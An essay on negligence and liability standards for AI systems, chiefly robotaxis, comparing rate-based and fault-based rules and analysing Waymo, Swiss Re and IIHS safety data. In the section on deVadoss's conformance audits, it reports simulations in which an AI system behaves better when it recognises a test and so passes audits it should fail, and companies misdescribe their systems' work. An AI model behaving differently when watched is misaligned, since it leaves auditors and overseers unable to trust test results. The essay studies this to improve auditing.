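None of these statutes or bills would let a robotaxi company defeat an injured person's suit by citing its fleet's injury rate. In *Reasonable AI*, Iowa law professor Diamantis (2025) proposes a negligence standard that would. An AI system would be negligent if it injured people more often than the average across all humans and AI systems doing the same task. If it injured people less often than that, the company behind it would owe the people it injured nothing.

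### An average of humans and machines

Diamantis rejects two simpler comparisons. Measuring AI only against people would set too low a bar, because he expects AI to do better than people at many tasks. Measuring it only against other AI often isn't possible, because too few systems do the same job. Averaging everyone together gives courts a benchmark even when only one company runs robotaxis. For driving, it works out as:

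combined rate = (AI share of miles × AI injury rate) + (human share of miles × human injury rate)

In the running example, human drivers injure fifty people over a given distance and the fleet injures ten. If the fleet drives 10% of all miles, the combined rate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. If it drives 60%, the combined rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. The number of injuries that counts as reasonable therefore falls by almost half.

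Suppose a second company's robotaxis injure 30 people over that distance, and it has so few cars that they barely affect the average. Its cars would be reasonable under a limit of 46 and negligent under a limit of 26, even though the cars haven't changed. Diamantis considers this an advantage because the standard becomes stricter for AI as better systems spread.

The leading company is under no such pressure. As long as it runs nearly all the robotaxis, its own miles pull the average towards its own rate, and it can exceed the average only if its injury rate is higher than that of human drivers. Its software could get worse until it injured 49 people instead of ten, and the company would still owe nothing. If robotaxis replaced human drivers completely and one company ran them all, its own injury rate would be the limit. If several companies ran them, at least one would always be above average,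 however few people it injured, unless all were equally safe.

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes abandoning both driver negligence and product liability once highly automated vehicles make up a substantial share of traffic, because expert disputes over what the engineers could have achieved would cost too much. Diamantis's standard avoids those disputes by comparing rates, but it becomes most demanding in the same period, when the Bloomberg Law proposal would stop looking for fault.

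The outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the task. Diamantis compares actors "engaged in the same type of conduct" and gives accidents per mile driven as an example, which suggests driving as a whole. But the example fleet causes six red-light injuries for every five caused by human drivers. If the type of conduct is crossing junctions with signals, the fleet is negligent both when it drives 10% of the miles and the limit is 5.1, and when it drives 60% and the limit is 5.6. The limit becomes more lenient as the fleet's share grows because the fleet is worse than human drivers at this task and raises the average.

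In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, an interviewer asks Diamantis about a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone, even though the system has fewer accidents than the baseline. He confirms that the company would not be liable under his standard. He expects the standard to come from state legislation, partly because states already collect much of the data. Legislators would have to specify what happens to negligence per se. If they didn't, a pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light would rely on the red-light law instead, and the company's low injury rate would help it no more than it does now.

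Geistfeld's 2017 proposal sets a higher threshold, about twice as safe as human drivers. Johnson (2021) cites it as a case for using state tort law and federal regulation together. The proposal makes an exception for programming errors, for which manufacturers stay liable, but this may be hard to apply to software that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line.

The idea that automated driving should reduce total harm began as a condition for licensing. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, credit it to an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. In 2017 the commission concluded that governments should not license automated systems unless they promised at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". German carmakers have since made this their main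 measure of acceptable safety. The commission also wanted product liability to govern the harm that automated cars cause, so a manufacturer that met the condition could still have to pay. Diamantis uses the licensing condition as a defence against claims by people the cars hit.

### Lives saved and culpable acts

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes that the law treat the software as a "Computer Driver". A court or jury could find it negligent whenever it drove with less care than expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be responsible.

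Under this rule the pedestrian wins easily, because an attentive human would have stopped. She also avoids an expensive argument about software design. Koopman and Widen think ordinary negligence law handles everyday crashes more cheaply than product liability. In their example, the owner of an automated car goes to sleep in a seat that the manufacturer built to recline, and the car runs a red light and kills someone on a marked crossing. A person who drove that way would probably be negligent, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to hold a computer driver to a lower standard.

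They also answer the company's argument about lives saved. They write that neither tort law nor criminal law accepts a statistical argument about whether someone is culpable. A person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and forty years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light and causes a crash. A good history may reduce the penalty, and they think a system that halves deaths should get no more leniency than that unless lawmakers decide to override tort and criminal law for computer drivers.

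That accurately describes the law in cases such as *Martin*, but it doesn't answer Diamantis, who wants to change the law. The comparison with a lifesaver who commits homicide is also imperfect, because rescuing people and killing someone are separate acts. A robotaxi company could say its case is more like that of a vaccine that protects millions and harms a few. The same decision to release the product leads to both results.

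The company's answer works only if the benefit cannot be had without the harm. A manufacturer that could have removed a vaccine's side effect for a few pence per dose would have a poor excuse for leaving it in. In the example, a $150 check would prevent five of the six red-light injuries, and the fleet would still spare everyone it spares now. The benefit to the forty people is therefore as separate from the harm to the pedestrian as the rescues are from the homicide. If no affordable check existed, the company's case would be much stronger.

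Koopman and Widen also imagine automated vehicles that halve total deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. Most people would probably find this unacceptable, but the reason depends on numbers that the example leaves out. Suppose human drivers kill a hundred people, four of them children at school buses, and the automated vehicles kill fifty such children and nobody else. The children are far worse off, and everyone else is safer at their expense. Now suppose the automated vehicles kill two people, both children at school buses. Children are then safer too, even though they are still the only victims.

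The objection to transferring risk applies only when deaths among the children rise. A 2020 European Commission report likewise recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls. A legislature that adopted Diamantis's standard could add this condition, but it would have to decide which categories count.

In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. If human drivers kill a hundred pedestrians, twenty of them at stop signs, and the automated cars kill ten, nobody has become less safe. The problem is that the manufacturer could have programmed the cars to stop. Koopman and Widen say that a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it rather than ignore it.

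A low injury total can hide harm caused by the driving software. In one example, a company's cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average vehicle, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. Turning on the driving software makes the cars more dangerous, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the brakes. The company would pass Diamantis's test and pay nothing for the harm its driving software added.

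Judging crashes one at a time can also miss problems. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. A jury looking at any one crash would find the driver behind at fault, and nobody would notice that the robotaxis brake unpredictably. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on crashes it is to blame for and on all crashes it is in.

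### One design, millions of trips

The computer-driver rule assumes that software misses a light the way a person does. A developer may reply that nobody decided anything at the junction, and that its engineers made one set of design choices for millions of trips, which led to many safe stops and a few missed ones. *New Ventures in Tort Theory* (2020) takes this argument furthest, calling a liability system built on individual fault "utterly obsolete" once individuals no longer drive. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019) reaches a less drastic conclusion, finding that several familiar negligence rules still work in an economic model of roads shared by algorithms and human drivers.

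Fennell explains why people judge machines by their error rates and each other by single acts. In her example, a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient once in a million operations. When it happens, the surgeon looks negligent, because another quick count would have prevented it. If the hospital instead buys a sponge-counting machine that fails just as rarely, a court would probably find no negligence unless the hospital could have bought a better machine at a reasonable price.

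The difference between the surgeon and the machine comes from what each could have done at the critical moment. People assume that a surgeon can always pay a little more attention, but a machine can't, and the hospital can't call in a human checker only for the one operation in which the machine will fail. Likewise, if the robotaxi misses one red light in a million and meets a hundred a day, an attendant would have to ride in it for about 27 years to catch a single mistake.

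This is the best argument for judging software by a rate. But it supports using the rate at red lights, weighed against the cost of improving it, rather than the company's 80% figure.

Fennell has doubts about a standard based on injury rates. Tort law pairs one injurer with one victim, but under such a standard courts would look for carelessness in the injurer's dealings with everybody. She quotes Cardozo's remark that "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." The standard also has an awkward effect on incentives, because the more a fleet drives, the smaller any one lapse looks beside its total mileage, even though every extra mile adds some risk.

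She instead suggests making the users of automated systems strictly liable for each failure, since human drivers are already liable for lapses that nobody could avoid entirely. Manufacturers are already strictly liable when a single item leaves the factory with a flaw, however good their quality control. She replies to the complaint that this treats machines more harshly than people by saying that comparing one human act with a machine's whole record is comparing apples with "orchards".

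The case for judging AI by its injury rate rests partly on the difficulty of finding fault in complicated software. Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that scholars have exaggerated this difficulty. Courts have long allowed juries to infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident, a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Modern machines' detailed logs make such inferences easier, and nobody has to find the faulty line of code. A log from the robotaxi might show that it had a clear view of the light for eight seconds and never slowed. That would prove that something went wrong with this car, but not that the company could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

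Responsibility is even harder to assign when one person relies on another's AI. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines negligence from the users' position. Suppose a hospital's program misreads one scan in a thousand and its radiologists misread three. The hospital has a good reason to buy the program. But a doctor who knows only the error rate can't tell which scan the program will misread, so it is hard to blame her for trusting it on the wrong one. The hospital and the developer can compare rates and look for patterns in the errors, so if the law is to hold someone responsible for those errors, it should probably be them. Neither the program's lower error rate nor the difficulty of assigning blame is a reason for the patient whose scan was misread to bear the loss.

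### The cost of never lapsing

Courts that punish every lapse demand a consistency whose burden would sometimes outweigh its benefits. The law professor Mark Grady has developed this point in articles since 1988, and Fennell builds on them. Grady argues that taking a precaution without fail is a greater burden than the individual efforts added together, because people can't keep up their attention indefinitely.

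Suppose recounting the sponges takes $1 of a surgeon's time, and a sponge left in a patient does $500,000 of harm. Under the Hand formula, the surgeon was plainly negligent on the day she forgot one. But she couldn't know in advance which day that would be, so to prevent the mistake, the hospital would have to pay someone to count in every operation. If that costs $50 each time and prevents one accident in a million operations, the hospital spends $50 per operation to prevent an average of 50 cents of harm.

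Grady sees some advantages in holding people liable even for rare lapses. Someone who drives twice as far will lapse about twice as often, so this liability works as a tax on the amount of driving. He also doubts that courts could excuse rare lapses, because friends and colleagues would have to testify to the defendant's careful habits. Robotaxi logs largely remove that problem, since a court could count the red lights that the cars ran.

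Cooter and Porat would excuse a lapse if the defendant proved that she had taken reasonable steps beforehand to make lapses rare, known as second-order precaution. She would have to prove this because she has the evidence. Under present law, a driver gains nothing in court by recording how carefully she drives. If a good record could excuse a lapse, she would have a reason to keep a record and to drive carefully.

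This defence comes close to judging the rate of lapses, but it compares that rate with the rate reasonable preparation would produce, not with other drivers' rate. The company would also have two problems using it. Cooter and Porat admit that the defence would worsen incentives in activities that put outsiders at risk, including driving, because people would drive more if they were no longer liable for their lapses. They also write that the difference between the two kinds of precaution disappears when the fault is in a product's design, and a flaw in software that every robotaxi shares looks very much like a design defect.

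They are more persuasive on how liability for lapses can push people towards worse precautions. In their example, precaution A costs 100 and leaves 300 of accidental harm, all from lapses. Precaution B costs 120 and leaves 350 of harm, all from natural causes for which nobody is liable. A is better for society because its total cost is 400, compared with 470 for B. But someone who chooses A pays 400, including damages, while someone who chooses B pays only 120. A defence for reasonable lapses would reduce what they pay under A to 100, so people would choose A.

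A robotaxi company could face a similar choice. It might make its cars so hesitant that they never run a red light but are often hit from behind, in crashes the other driver pays for. If the company were liable for every red light its cars ran, it would benefit from this change even if total injuries rose. A court that looked at total injuries would see that the change was a mistake.

In a footnote, Cooter and Porat raise the question closest to the company's argument. A driver greatly reduces the risk she poses by fitting expensive safety devices that the law doesn't require, but then has a lapse that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. Cooter and Porat ask whether the devices should count in her favour, and leave the answer to future research.

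They also propose a rule for repeated harms based on totals. If a hospital causes *n* units of harm in a year and would have caused *m* with reasonable care, it pays for *n* − *m*, so the court doesn't have to work out which injuries the carelessness caused. For the robotaxi company, *n* is the ten injuries with its current software and *m* is the five it would have caused with the $150 check, so it pays for five. The fifty injuries from human drivers don't affect the amount.

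Such a rule would solve a problem with proving causation. In another of Cooter and Porat's examples, a driver's poor preparation raises the chance of an accident from 3% to 4%. When an accident happens, he can say it would probably have happened anyway, and under the usual test he pays nothing. One option they mention is to make him pay a quarter of the damages, since his carelessness accounts for one accident in four. The pedestrian doesn't need this help, because the check would have prevented five in six red-light injuries. She would need it if the best available check prevented only two in six.

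### When a risk falls elsewhere

A wrong choice can reduce one risk while increasing another. *Offsetting Risks* (Porat, 2007) describes a doctor choosing between two treatments. Each has a 10% chance of causing harm, valued at 5,000 for Treatment A and 4,000 for Treatment B, so the expected losses are 500 and 400. The doctor carelessly chooses A, and the patient suffers the harm of 5,000.

Under present law the doctor pays all 5,000. But B had risks too, so the wrong choice added only 100 to the patient's expected loss. Porat would reduce the damages in proportion:

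5,000 × (500 − 400) ÷ 500 = 1,000

The doctor is still negligent and pays damages, but under this rule a doctor who chooses A expects to pay 100, equal to the extra risk the choice creates. Porat argues that full damages make doctors practise defensively, and that patients pay for it. He would apply the principle mainly where a precaution helps and harms the same person, but he extends it to some cases where the reduced risk was to third parties or society.

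Under the principle, the only risks that count are those the missing precaution would have created. Installing the $150 check would not have put any of the forty people the company spared back in danger, so their safety does not offset the failure to install it.

The result changes if the check has side effects. Suppose it prevents five red-light injuries but makes the cars brake abruptly, causing three injuries in rear-end collisions. At $200,000 an injury, the check prevents a net $400,000 of harm and costs $300,000, so leaving it out is still negligent. But the collisions offset three-fifths of the benefit, so the pedestrian would receive only two-fifths of her loss, or $80,000 if she lost $200,000.

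Porat accepts that this undercompensates victims and would use private or social insurance to cover the shortfall. He also concedes that corrective justice, the principle that a wrongdoer should repair the wrong done to the victim, supports the present rule. His best reply is that patients get cheaper and better medicine in return. The pedestrian has no such exchange with the robotaxi company. She may never have used its cars, and she would give up $120,000 because the check would have endangered people in other cars.

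Porat later argued that negligence law contains several such mismatches between risks and damages. Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, replied that tort law has its own internal standard for how the two should match, and that none of Porat's examples is a problem under it. Their underlying disagreement is about what damages are for. An award of 5,000 is too much if damages are meant to set a price on risk, but if they are meant to repair what the doctor did to this patient, 1,000 is not enough because she lost 5,000.

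### The same fleet under five rules

The running example shows what each rule would encourage the company to do. The ten injuries cost $200,000 each, and six happen at red lights. The $300,000 check prevents five of those six. Assume that the company is not at fault for the other four injuries and that the red-light victims can prove what happened.

| The company pays for | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | Does it buy the check? |
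|---|---|---|---|
| Each red-light injury | $1.2 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Injuries only if its rate exceeds the combined rate (Diamantis) | $0 | $300,000 | No |
| Red-light injuries unless it proves reasonable preparation (Cooter and Porat) | $1.2 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| Harm above what reasonable care would leave (Cooter and Porat) | $1 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| Every injury, regardless of fault | $2 million | $1.3 million | Yes |

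Only Diamantis's rule gives the company no reason to buy a check that would save far more than it costs. The fleet is already well below the limit, whether the limit is 46 or 26, so injuring five fewer people would not reduce the damages the company owes. Diamantis designed the standard so that companies would release all the systems that make people safer and only those. It works for that decision, but it has little effect on a company that has already met it.

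His rule has advantages when liability could drive a company out of business. Suppose the robotaxi company earns $1 million before paying for damages or the check. If it has to pay for every injury, it loses $300,000 and closes. Human drivers take over its trips, and injuries rise to fifty. Under the combined rate, it stays open and injures ten people. The other three rules do better than either, because under them the company buys the check, stays profitable and injures five people.

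If the company earns only $400,000, having to pay for each red-light injury would also force it to close. The two rules from Cooter and Porat would still let it stay open with the check installed. But a court applying them would have to work out what reasonable preparation involves and how many injuries would still happen despite it, which is far harder than comparing two injury rates.

The closures also depend on the company paying for the harm it does while receiving nothing for the harm it prevents. If competing human taxi drivers and their insurers paid for most of their fifty injuries, their fares would have to rise, and robotaxis could charge more. Fennell also favours the economist Steven Shavell's proposal that governments subsidise an activity that benefits others instead of excusing the injuries it causes. A subsidy of $400,000 would keep the company open even if it had to pay for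 every injury. Those payments would compensate the injured and give the company a reason to keep wanting the check.

The table doesn't show who bears the remaining losses. Five people are injured even with the check installed, and if the company has a complete defence of reasonable preparation, it pays none of them. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* objects to the Hand formula because it lets people impose "reasonable" risks on others without paying for the results. The combined rate lets a company impose more risk this way than the Hand formula does, because the company can also refuse cheap precautions and still count as reasonable.

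### A failure rate with an expiry date

Regulators could make a statistical limit a fixed duty. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) suggests a way to do this for AI systems in general. A company would file a record of the system version it runs, the situations it expects the system to face, the highest failure rate it promises, how long that promise lasts, and what will replace the system if the company has to withdraw it. An audit would test whether the system keeps to that rate, and a monitor would then check for deterioration.

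In his main example, the promised failure rate is below 5%, and an auditor checks 400 tasks. The system passes if it fails at most eleven of them, or 2.75%. This margin allows for luck, so that a system that really fails 5% of the time would pass at most one audit in forty. To show with the same confidence that a system misses fewer than one red light in a million, the auditor would have to check about 3.7 million red lights and find no misses. The fleet in the example meets that many in about eighteen days, but if its true rate is one miss in a million, it would probably miss three or four and fail the audit.

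Up to this point the system resembles Britain's "acceptably low" risk of infractions. But deVadoss adds a fixed duty that allows no weighing. If regulation requires the record, a company breaches that duty by running the system after the record expires or the monitor raises an alarm, and he argues that negligence per se would then apply. He compares the record to an airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules.

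The two breaches may not help the pedestrian equally. Running on an expired record looks a lot like the chiropractor's missing licence. If the software was as good the day after expiry as the day before, the lapse doesn't show carelessness towards her. An ignored alarm is much better evidence of carelessness, because the company had reason to believe its cars were getting worse.

An audit of the whole system can also miss a small group completely, as in the school-bus example. deVadoss simulates a system that fails 2% of the time in general but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its work. The overall failure rate is 2.13%, and the system passes the 400-task audit about 85% of the time, even though this group's failure rate is three times the limit. A larger audit makes this problem worse because it measures the overall rate more precisely, and with 1,600 tasks the system almost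 always passes. An auditor would need about 31,200 tasks to promise this group the same protection.

Companies could also manipulate the record. When deVadoss's simulated companies faced no penalty for misdescribing the work their systems do, only 2.4% described it truthfully, and most made it sound easier than it was. A large enough penalty, based on the work the systems actually encountered, almost eliminated undeserved passes. An AI system could also pass undeservedly by recognising an audit. A system that failed 6% of the time in ordinary use but behaved better whenever it noticed a test wrongly passed about 74% of the time. When auditors secretly drew their sample from ordinary use, the rate of wrongful passes fell to 0.2%. All these results come from simulations, not real AI systems.

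When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised the alarm in every run, after an average of 55 more tasks, but when the rate rose only to 8%, it did so in fewer than half the runs. A robotaxi company could therefore comply with every duty in its record while its cars got somewhat worse.

The duty to withdraw also strengthens the company's argument about human drivers. Suppose the cars deteriorate from ten injuries to twenty and the monitor raises the alarm. According to the record, human drivers will take over, and they would injure fifty. Unlike stopping at a red light, which endangers nobody, withdrawing the cars would lead to thirty more injuries. The company could plausibly claim the excuse from *Tedla* that obeying would have been more dangerous, and its injury rate would be the right evidence. deVadoss would have companies report the harm the replacement causes, so that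 regulators don't mistake a fall in AI incidents for an improvement in safety. A regulator drafting such a duty for robotaxis could require a repair by a fixed date, and withdrawal only if the cars had become more dangerous than the drivers who would replace them.

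## What fleet statistics can and cannot show

The 80% figure in the running example is invented, but Waymo, which has published the largest record of driverless travel, reports a slightly higher real one. Its figures are good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but they contain very little about how often the cars break any particular traffic law.

### Waymo's record

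By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. That is about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. The counts include crashes regardless of who caused them.

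| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways into each other | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
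| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Cars that often ran red lights would probably have many intersection crashes, and Waymo's cars have very few. In that respect, its real fleet looks much better than the invented one, which causes slightly more red-light injuries than human drivers do. But the intersection row doesn't separate crashes at red lights from other intersection crashes, or show which driver ran the light.

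Waymo has half as many rear-end injury crashes as would be expected from human drivers, but they make up almost half of its injury crashes instead of about a sixth, because other crashes fell much further. Research such as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal government. This method doesn't need mileage data, which most companies keep private, but without it the research cannot show whether any type of crash has become more or less common per mile.

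Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) reports no statistically significant increase in any of eleven crash types over 56.7 million miles. The overall reduction has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so luck is not a plausible explanation for it.

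In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. It subtracted the crashes its cars had from the number it estimated human drivers would have had, and assumed at least one injured person in each avoided crash. Nobody could identify any of the 841 people, and the total depends on how Waymo makes its estimate for human drivers.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

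It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, yet it would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with one crash in 200 miles.

Finally, Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, which federal researchers put at 32% of all injury crashes. This raises the expected number by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be compared with about 696 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 74% instead of 82%. Dropping the correction would be unfair to Waymo, since the company has to report every injury that anyone alleges. But the estimate is national, and drivers in Phoenix may report crashes less often than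 drivers in San Francisco. The figure for serious injuries doesn't include this correction.

Location makes a larger difference. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. So the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. The benchmarks also change between releases; San Francisco's was 7.25 in Waymo's figures to March 2026. Using that number with the newer crash data would raise the city's reduction by less than one percentage point, so the revision is not a reason to distrust the result.

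None of the five areas has much snow, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then, the benchmark is too low and the real reduction is larger.

The headline figures also pool every version of the software since the service began. Waymo says it does this because smaller samples give less certain results. Subtracting one data release from the next allows a rough check. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the cars drove about 51 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, or roughly 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.7 up to March. Recent software seems no worse than older software, though three months can include several versions, and the company may still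 revise some reports.

### Insurance claims

In a study co-written by several Waymo researchers, the reinsurance company Swiss Re instead counted liability claims, which people make against the insurer of whoever they blame for a crash. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities with claims against human drivers, adjusted by postal area. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

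Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so part of the benefit might come from features such as automatic emergency braking rather than the driving software. The study therefore also compared them with only those human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, which suggests that vehicle age explains very little.

Claims are closer to the legal question than crash counts, because when someone hits a stationary robotaxi, a claim against Waymo seldom follows. But a claim is only an allegation, and some injured people never make one. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything also produces no claim.

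### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, paid for the most independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. It kept 736 of these, excluding incidents off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris.

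Human drivers would not have reported most of these incidents to the police. So the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%, and counted both answers as reportable. Waymo cars driving themselves accounted for 64 of the 159.

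Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles gave a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. Smaller categories contain very few crashes. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Collisions with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but there were only three, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it.

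The IIHS study didn't add unreported human crashes to the benchmark, and it used whole urban areas, including places that Waymo's cars did not serve. For San Francisco, this produced a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's own estimate. The rate for Waymo's cars was still 76% lower than the human rate, because the study also excluded from Waymo's count minor injuries that nobody would have reported. Although the two methods produced very different human rates, both put Waymo's rate far below the human one.

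Even this study relied on Waymo's mileage data, because no other company publishes enough. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with people from Waymo and Swiss Re to write a checklist for such research.

### What critics say

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, says that crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The researchers largely agree. Companies had redacted part or all of nearly every crash description. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo replies that it publishes the mileage and report numbers behind its results, so anyone can repeat the calculation. That answers the complaint about Waymo's arithmetic, but outsiders still can't calculate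 its competitors' crash rates.

Another objection is that the human average is too easy to beat because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It has also compared its software, in simulations, with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. It can't turn that model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a useful baseline, but write that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

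Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as one of their benchmarks. They found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. But at the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator, and automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial contact. Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover enough types of crashes for a comparison like its own.

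Empty cars are a better reason for caution. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including people outside the car, and that airbags inflate even when the seat is empty. Crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the result.

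Empty miles affect what the result means for a city. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger aboard. That is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, because human taxi drivers also travel without passengers.

### Too few deaths to count

Death rates are much harder to compare because fatal crashes are rare. If a fleet has a true rate of *r* fatal crashes per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians usually reject a rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so with 95% confidence:

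*r* < 3 ÷ *n*

This is known as the rule of three. A record of 100 million miles without a fatal crash shows only that a fleet's fatal crash rate is below 3 per 100 million miles. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a fatal crash to show that it was below that rate.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be just enough if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo was not to blame, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 with one fatal crash, 6.3 with two, and 7.8 with three. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, but any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes involving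 serious injury or worse.

The national figure counts deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes, so it isn't quite the right benchmark either. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
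| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

Waymo has had one fatal crash and has driven far enough to beat the higher rate but not the lower one. The higher rate is probably too generous to Waymo, because deaths are more common on fast roads, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough in its areas to show a significant difference in deaths. It would pass 395 million miles in early 2027 at its spring 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month.

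No single version of the software is likely to get that far. If a version ran for three months, covered 51 million miles and killed nobody, the company could conclude only that the version's death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit five times the national rate. By then the engineers would probably have replaced it.

### How a falling injury rate can hide a breach

More miles would eventually settle the question about deaths, but they wouldn't show whether the cars obey a particular rule. Suppose the fleet in the running example injures ten people over 10 million miles, and human drivers would injure fifty over the same distance. About once every thousand miles, a car reaches a railway crossing with flashing red lights, where the law requires it to stop. Human drivers fail to stop 1% of the time. The software mistakes some of these signals for ordinary warning lights and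 fails to stop 3% of the time. One failure in 500 injures somebody.

| | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries | 50 | 10 |
| Flashing crossings reached | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures to stop | 100 | 300 |
| Average injuries from those failures | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The fleet breaks this law three times as often as people do, yet it causes 80% fewer injuries. If it stopped as reliably as human drivers, it would injure 9.6 people on average instead of ten, and the reduction would be 80.8%, a difference too small to notice in the total. If each approach to a crossing covers about a hundred feet, the 10,000 approaches make up less than 200 of the 10 million miles.

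Injuries at the crossings would eventually reveal the fault. After 100 million miles there would be about six, when human drivers would have caused two, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Counting failures to stop would reveal the same gap after only 200,000 miles, because only one failure in 500 hurts anyone.

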